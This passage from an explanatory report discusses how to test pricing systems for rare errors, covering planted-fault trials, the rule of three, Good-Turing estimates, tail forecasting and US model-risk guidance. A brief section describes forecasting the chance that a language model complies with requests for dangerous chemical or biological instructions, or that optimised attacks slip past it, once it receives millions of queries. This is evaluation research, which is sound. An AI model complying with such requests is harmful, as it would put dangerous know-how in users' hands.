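The adjustments were still worth making, since the firm can now catch most errors caused by slow sales. But they barely improved its ability to find a kind of error it had never seen, which is the ability it most needs in unfamiliar conditions.

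This works well for an automated test, which a developer can reset. Human testers cannot forget the slow-sales errors they have already seen, so the firm would need new testers or a kind of error the builders had kept secret.

Published trials only partly separate development from testing. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their auditing tools on only six of the 14 behaviours, so the other eight could serve as a fairer test. The materials study used separate files for development and testing, but the same two types of fault appeared in both. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) used three collections of real faults to select settings for planting faults, then checked those settings on a fourth collection. The selected settings reduced the number of planted faults by up to 55.6%, and the faults typically remained as realistic and as hard to detect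 as before.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Software engineers have planted faults in programs for decades. They call a program with a small artificial fault a mutant, and a test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects. The practice assumes that tests which catch mutants also catch real faults.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked this on five Java programs, using 357 real faults that developers had fixed and 230,000 mutants. For each real fault, it compared a set of tests that missed the fault with the same set plus one test that exposed it. For 73% of the real faults, the added test also caught more mutants. Sets of tests that caught a larger share of the mutants tended to find more real faults, even when they ran the same parts of the program.

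The correlation found in the study supports using planted errors to compare two tests. The study did not set out to interpret absolute scores, so it does not show that a team that finds 65% of planted errors will find 65% of real ones.

The other 95 real faults had no matching mutants. Just and colleagues thought better ways of making mutants could cover 32 of them, but saw no obvious way to cover the remaining 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified method, which no small change to a correct program would reproduce. The invented firm's linear model has this sort of fault, since it assumes every home sells in four months. Builders who made only small changes to a sound model would be unlikely to plant it.

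DeepCrime applies the idea to neural networks. It changes the training data or settings and retrains the network, so the change affects what the network learns. Its developers based the changes on real faults. They proposed 35 kinds of change and implemented 24, which *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) traces to 793 real faults. That paper also notes that DeepCrime makes one change at a time, while a real fault can involve several.

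Ahmed and colleagues' 2025 study compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, which alters a network after training, on 86 real faults. They trained each network five times and recorded how often each test input exposed the fault. If *M*(*t*) is that frequency for the planted fault on input *t*, and *F*(*t*) is the frequency for the real one, their two measures are:

coupling = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) / Σ *M*(*t*)

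overlap = Σ min(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*)) / Σ max(*M*(*t*), *F*(*t*))

Suppose 10 inputs always expose a planted fault and 40 always expose a real one, with 6 in common. Coupling is 6/10, or 0.60, and overlap is 6/44, or 0.14. Most inputs that expose the planted fault also expose the real one, but the planted fault reproduces only a small part of the real one's behavior.

The actual results were similar. Most of DeepCrime's fault types had a median coupling above 0.50 and a median overlap between about 0.15 and 0.25. DeepCrime did significantly better than DeepMutation++ on both measures. However, Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier findings that planting faults before training, which makes them more realistic, can take 60 or even 150 times as long.

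Two aspects of the study limit what a pricing firm can conclude from it. Both tools imitated the 19 faults in training data, such as missing or inconsistent values, less realistically than faults in training programs. Errors outside the training distribution also come from gaps in the data, so they may be hard to imitate too. The study covered only classification, while most pricing models use regression, which predicts a number.

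A follow-up study gives weaker support for DeepCrime. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, trained a model to imitate DeepCrime's faults without retraining the network each time, then compared several methods on 12 real faults:

| Method | Median overlap with the real fault |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes as large as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
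| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

TensorMutation significantly outperformed only DeepMutation++. DeepCrime's median was barely higher than that of the random changes, but 12 faults are too few to rank the methods reliably.

The planted faults were also milder than the real ones. For the ten real faults with enough data, DeepCrime's faults typically caused about a quarter as many wrong answers. The researchers suspect that the collections of real faults favour severe ones because people are more likely to notice and report them. Collections of pricing incidents would have the same bias, since a textbook priced at $23 million attracts more attention than a forecast that is 6% too high.

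The trial of planted errors in the database study overestimated detection power. Four rule-based checks caught every planted error of their kind, and the checks based on a model's judgment caught most of theirs, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the language model had actually given. A trial could also underestimate detection power if its planted errors are milder than real ones.

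The difference most likely comes from how the researchers chose the errors. In the database study, the planted errors came from the same checklist as the checks, so each kind of error had a check. DeepCrime instead looks for faults that are detectable but not trivial. A pricing firm should therefore have its builders choose errors without seeing the test's list of checks. It should also record real errors that surface later and count how many the test would have caught.

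Language models may help builders plant more realistic errors. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) argues that fixed rules are poorly suited to making realistic faults and reports using a language model to write faults at industrial scale. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports that faults written by language models led to the detection of substantially more real bugs than rule-based faults did, but fewer of the altered programs compiled and more were duplicates.

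Duplicate planted errors would make a trial look larger than it is, as clustered errors do. The builders can compare each planted error with real incidents before using it. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) lists three ways to do this for software, including checking whether the tests that reveal a real bug also catch the planted one.

### Trials on pricing systems

A limited search found no published study that measures how many errors a stress test catches in a pricing system. One may exist, and firms may have run trials without publishing them. The evidence above comes from ordinary software, neural network classifiers, and language models, so a pricing firm can use it to design a trial but not to predict the score.

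*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026), the closest work found, plants faults in an artificial credit scorecard. The scorecard estimates how likely a borrower is to default and approves anyone who scores at least 550. In one version, a customer using 90% of their credit limit should score 536 and be declined. The planted fault changes one weight from -0.4 to +0.7, which raises the customer's score to 561, so the scorecard approves the loan.

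An automated check runs 40 chosen inputs through each version and finds this fault on its own, so the study gives testers no credit for faults the check has already reported. A pricing firm should do the same if it wants to know what its testers catch that its software misses.

The scorecard study does not measure detection power. Its published results come from scripted policies used as reference points, not from people or AI agents. The six versions contain five faults, and the automated check reports three of them. That leaves two faults for testers to find, so a tester could score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

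## What a test that finds no errors shows

If a stress test finds no errors in a pricing system, the system may be sound. But its errors may also be too rare to appear in the sample, or may occur in conditions the testers never tried. Testers can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how common the missed errors are, but only in the kinds of conditions they sampled.

### The chance of catching a rare error

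Suppose a share *p* of a system's prices is wrong, and a tester checks *n* prices drawn at random. Each draw lands on a correct price with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For an error that affects one price in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Prices checked | Chance of catching at least one error |
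|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A tester who checks 1,000 prices and finds them all correct has learned very little about an error much rarer than one in 1,000. If the tester can generate the condition that causes the error, importance sampling needs far fewer runs than random sampling to estimate how often it occurs.

In the formula, *p* is the error's frequency in the data from which the tester draws. If the condition that causes the error never occurs in those data, *p* is zero, and the tester has no chance of catching the error, however large *n* is. The invented home-resale firm would not find the error that the tree model makes in a slump, no matter how many of its past sales it checked.

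Buying longer records may not help much. Suppose the invented firm obtains data for 300 months. Under the normal distribution assumed earlier, growth falls below -1.7% in about 0.08% of months. If months are independent, the records have about a 21% chance of containing at least one such month. Checking more sales per month does not change that chance.

### The rule of three

Now suppose the tester runs 3,000 independent scenarios and finds no errors. To set a limit on the error rate, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

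(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 3,000 × log(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The general limit is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The 0.1% limit has 95% confidence because a system with a higher error rate would pass all 3,000 runs less than 5% of the time. The probability that the system's error rate is below 0.1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good such systems usually are. Even an error rate of 0.1% may be too high, because a firm that prices 1,000 homes a day would average one error a day.

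If the hypothetical firm drew its 3,000 scenarios from its own records, the limit would apply to conditions like those in the records but not to a slump.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the tester drew 100 homes from each of 30 months, and any error affects every home in that month. The 3,000 runs then amount to only 30 independent ones, and the limit is about 10% of months. The rule does not apply to runs chosen by a search algorithm, because the algorithm does not draw scenarios at their natural frequency.

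A repair resets the count of error-free runs. If the tester finds an error in run 2,000, a developer fixes it, and the remaining 1,000 runs produce no errors, only those 1,000 runs tested the current system. The limit is then 0.3%.

### When the checks miss some errors

The rule of three assumes that the tester recognises every wrong price. If the reference check recognises only a share *d* of them, a run exposes an error with probability *p* × *d*, and the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *d*):

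| Share of wrong prices recognised | Limit after 3,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 80% | 0.125% | 3,750 |
| 25% | 0.4% | 12,000 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough |

A single average for *d* can mislead, because if the check never detects a certain kind of error, extra runs do not lower the upper limit on how often that error occurs.

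Planted-error trials measure detection power for the whole procedure, which gives one verdict on each system. Here the managers need a rough idea of how often new systems are faulty. If π is that share, *d* is now the power of the whole test and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then:

chance of an error after a clean result = π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose half of the invented firm's new systems contain an error. With the 65% power and 5% false-alarm rate of the firm's first blind trial, a clean result lowers the chance of an error from 50% to 27%. The testers found two of the eight planted errors involving slow sales, so if the managers are worried only about those errors, a clean result lowers the chance from 50% to 44%.

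The testers found all eight errors in falling markets, but eight is a small sample. If they had only a 69% chance of detecting each error, they would still have found all eight about 5% of the time. At that rate, a test that finds no errors leaves a 25% chance of an error in a falling market.

### Estimating what a test has not yet seen

The failures that a test does find can help a tester estimate how many kinds remain. Suppose the invented firm's tester runs 500 random scenarios on an early version of the system and sorts the failures into 14 types. Six types occur once, three occur twice, and the rest occur more often. If *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is:

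chance that the next run shows a new type = *f*₁ / *n* = 6/500 = 1.2%

This works because each of the 500 runs can be treated as the new one and compared with the other 499. Only six runs had a type of failure that occurred in no other run, so the next run should have about a 6 in 500 chance of producing a result not seen before. The estimate is rough, since chance could easily have produced three of these one-off failure types or ten.

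A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many types are still missing. The estimate is about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. In the invented example this is 36/6, or six more types, so the tester has probably found about 70% of all the types.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the first estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Software engineers now use it in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. If nothing has crashed, there are no types of crash to count, so Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, counts the different paths that inputs take through the program as types instead. A new crash would count as a new type, so the chance of seeing any new type is an upper limit on the chance of a new crash.

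In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested an image-reading library for a week. After 12 hours, it had run 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths through the code had each been taken by exactly one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given an upper limit on crashes of about 5 in 100 million after 12 hours, roughly 150 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. Most new paths are harmless, so the Good-Turing figure is a very cautious limit on crashes, but it also estimates how much of the program's behaviour has yet to appear in testing.

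The estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. The total was estimated at about 6,400 from the counts after 12 hours, and about 5,200 from the counts after 24 hours. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the second estimate.

A pricing firm could record which pricing rules and limits each scenario triggers. But tracking paths through the model would not help with the hypothetical firm's decision trees, because even inputs from a slump follow paths that the training data also followed.

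The Good-Turing estimate also covers only inputs the generator can produce, as Böhme acknowledges. If the generator never lengthens the wait for a sale, the 1.2% does not include errors caused by slow sales.

The method works best when a tester draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution. Many fuzzers instead choose inputs based on earlier results. Böhme's first study reported fairly low bias even for such a fuzzer, but three years later Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators made for random testing substantially understate the risk when used with these fuzzers. A pricing tester who uses a search algorithm should therefore estimate the risk from a separate set of random runs.

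New items that appear together cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose 100th run enters a rarely used branch with about a thousand steps. The number of steps seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the Good-Turing estimate is 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such step. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was one-fifth of Good-Turing's. Similarly, if all six of the invented firm's one-off failures had occurred in two scenarios, the better estimate would be 2/500, or 0.4%.

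Deciding what counts as a type is harder in pricing than in ecology. A researcher can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish caught both times. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) objects to using such methods in fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same fault. Similarly, a pricing tester could count errors on flats and errors on houses during a slump as one type of failure or two, which would change the estimate. The tester should define the types before the runs begin, but this only prevents them from choosing types to suit the result.

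### Forecasting rare failures from the worst results

A tester can also use prices that were nearly wrong to estimate how often the system makes errors that the test didn't find. Suppose the invented firm's system prices 1,000 random scenarios. Its forecast is more than 2% too high in 100 of them, more than 3% too high in ten and more than 4% too high in one. Forecasts that far off become ten times rarer with each extra percentage point, so if the pattern continues, the forecast will be more than 5% too high once in 10,000 scenarios. A sample of 1,000 would then have only a 9.5% chance of including such a forecast.

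Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method of this kind for language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request every time in a small test may comply once it has received millions of requests. They forecast the risk in four steps:

1. For each test query, measure the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it is tiny.
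2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in *n* should exceed, which is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The tests of the method mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

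Some of the other forecasts must have been very poor. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. But most of the probabilities were small, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

The method did less well in a later test on toxic prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

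Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. If the draws are independent, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. They argue that if a model's results on common inputs reveal little about its results on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can succeed.

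The invented firm's 1,000 scenarios have the same weakness if they come from its records. In that case, the near misses reflect ordinary variation between homes, while the errors in a slump come from the trees' flat forecasts. The true frequency of errors depends on how often slumps occur, which can't be determined from the line.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst results are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. But the training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it would not help a firm that has no examples of a slump and cannot simulate one.

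*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst result among unseen queries, using the random-sampling formula with *p* as the share of queries above a chosen level of risk. The forecasts were reliable in a test that used 30% of 7,725 queries for estimation and the other 70% for checking. This test was fairly easy, because the queries used for checking came from the same collection as those used for estimation and were little more than twice as numerous.

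All of these methods require future conditions to resemble the sampled ones, but their other assumptions differ:

| Method | What it estimates | Assumption about future cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Highest plausible error rate | They come from the sampled distribution |
| Good-Turing | Chance of a new type of failure | They come from the same generator, which has not changed |
| Forecast from the worst results | Frequency or size of rarer failures | They come from the sampled distribution, and rarer failures continue the same line |

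### What US rules ask firms to test

Since October 2025, a US rule has required mortgage lenders that use automated valuation models to adopt controls that include random sample testing. Lenders choose the sample size. If one valuation in 1,000 is wrong, a lender that checks 500 has a 39% chance of finding an error.

Random sampling is more useful for monitoring a model already in use, because the sample changes with the market. If a slump made 10% of valuations wrong, a sample taken beforehand could not reveal those errors, but a random sample of 30 valuations from the slump would include at least one of them 96% of the time. By then, though, the lender would already have relied on some of the wrong valuations, and it might have to wait for sale prices or pay appraisers to recognise the errors.

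Guidance for banks covers a wider range of models. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its examples of testing include out-of-sample tests, which use cases left out of training, and out-of-time tests, which use cases from a different period. It also suggests comparing alternative assumptions and checking data quality.

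SR 26-2 replaced guidance that was more specific about unusual conditions. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7, told banks to include "scenarios that are outside the range of ordinary expectations". The main differences for a stress tester are:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual scenarios | Include them in testing | No specific passage |
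| Extreme inputs | Use them to find where the model stops working | No specific passage |
| Data from calm periods | May not reflect stressed conditions | No specific warning |
| Changing markets | Monitor whether the model still works | Monitor whether the model still works |

A bank could therefore carry out every test named in SR 26-2 without trying inputs outside its recorded data. The 2011 wording would have directed a tester at the invented firm to try growth of -2% or -3%, although it did not specify how extreme the inputs should be.

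The new guidance does not discourage such tests and lets each bank choose its method. The regulators attribute the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, but do not explain why they dropped the passages on extreme conditions.

SR 26-2 is also not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a language model that sets prices. For such systems, it refers banks to their own risk management.

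### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a clean result only if the report describes the test as well as the outcome. The OCC's 2011 guidance lists the purpose, design and execution of the test plan, a summary of results with commentary, and a detailed analysis of informative samples. For errors outside the training data, a report needs further details. These are example entries for the invented firm:

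| What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version and parts tested | Tree model and bidding rule as of 1 June; manual changes to bids not tested |
| Operating range | Monthly price growth from -3% to +3% |
| Range of the training data | Growth from -0.5% to +1.5%; every home sold in four months |
| Definition of an error | Forecast more than 5% above the resale price |
| Reference check | Resale price calculated from growth and time to sell |
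| Source of the test cases | 100 homes from each of 30 months, drawn at random from the records |
| Results and repairs | No errors in 3,000 runs; one earlier error fixed, after which the testers started again |
| Detection power | Falling prices 8 of 8, slow sales 2 of 8; false-alarm rate 5% |
| Limit on the error rate | 0.1% of prices if errors are independent; about 10% of months if whole months go wrong |
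| Conditions not tested | Growth outside the training range; homes that take longer than four months to sell |
| Response to untested conditions | None agreed |

The managers have approved the system for price falls of up to 3% a month, but nobody has tested it on a fall of more than 0.5%. A summary that gave only the result "no errors in 3,000 runs" would be accurate but would omit this, the main problem. The managers should either narrow the operating range or have the testers build scenarios for falls between 0.5% and 3%.

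The report should also give the sizes of the largest misses, even if all were within the tolerance. Without them, a reader cannot tell a system that never missed by more than 1% from one that often missed by 4.9%.

Manual changes need their own entry because they can cause losses even when the model is right, as Zillow's shareholders alleged. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should track such overrides, and a high rate of them is often a sign that the model needs revision.

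When a firm cannot observe the right price, it should tell the people who rely on the system. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the earlier guidance, says that senior managers should be fully informed of the model's limitations in such cases. For the invented firm, that means explaining that the "resale prices" in the test came from a formula that assumed a four-month sale.

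The report should state which changes would require a new test. If the hypothetical firm retrains its model in July, the 3,000 error-free runs from June tested a different model. If homes start taking seven months to sell, the June runs no longer represent the market, even if the model hasn't changed.
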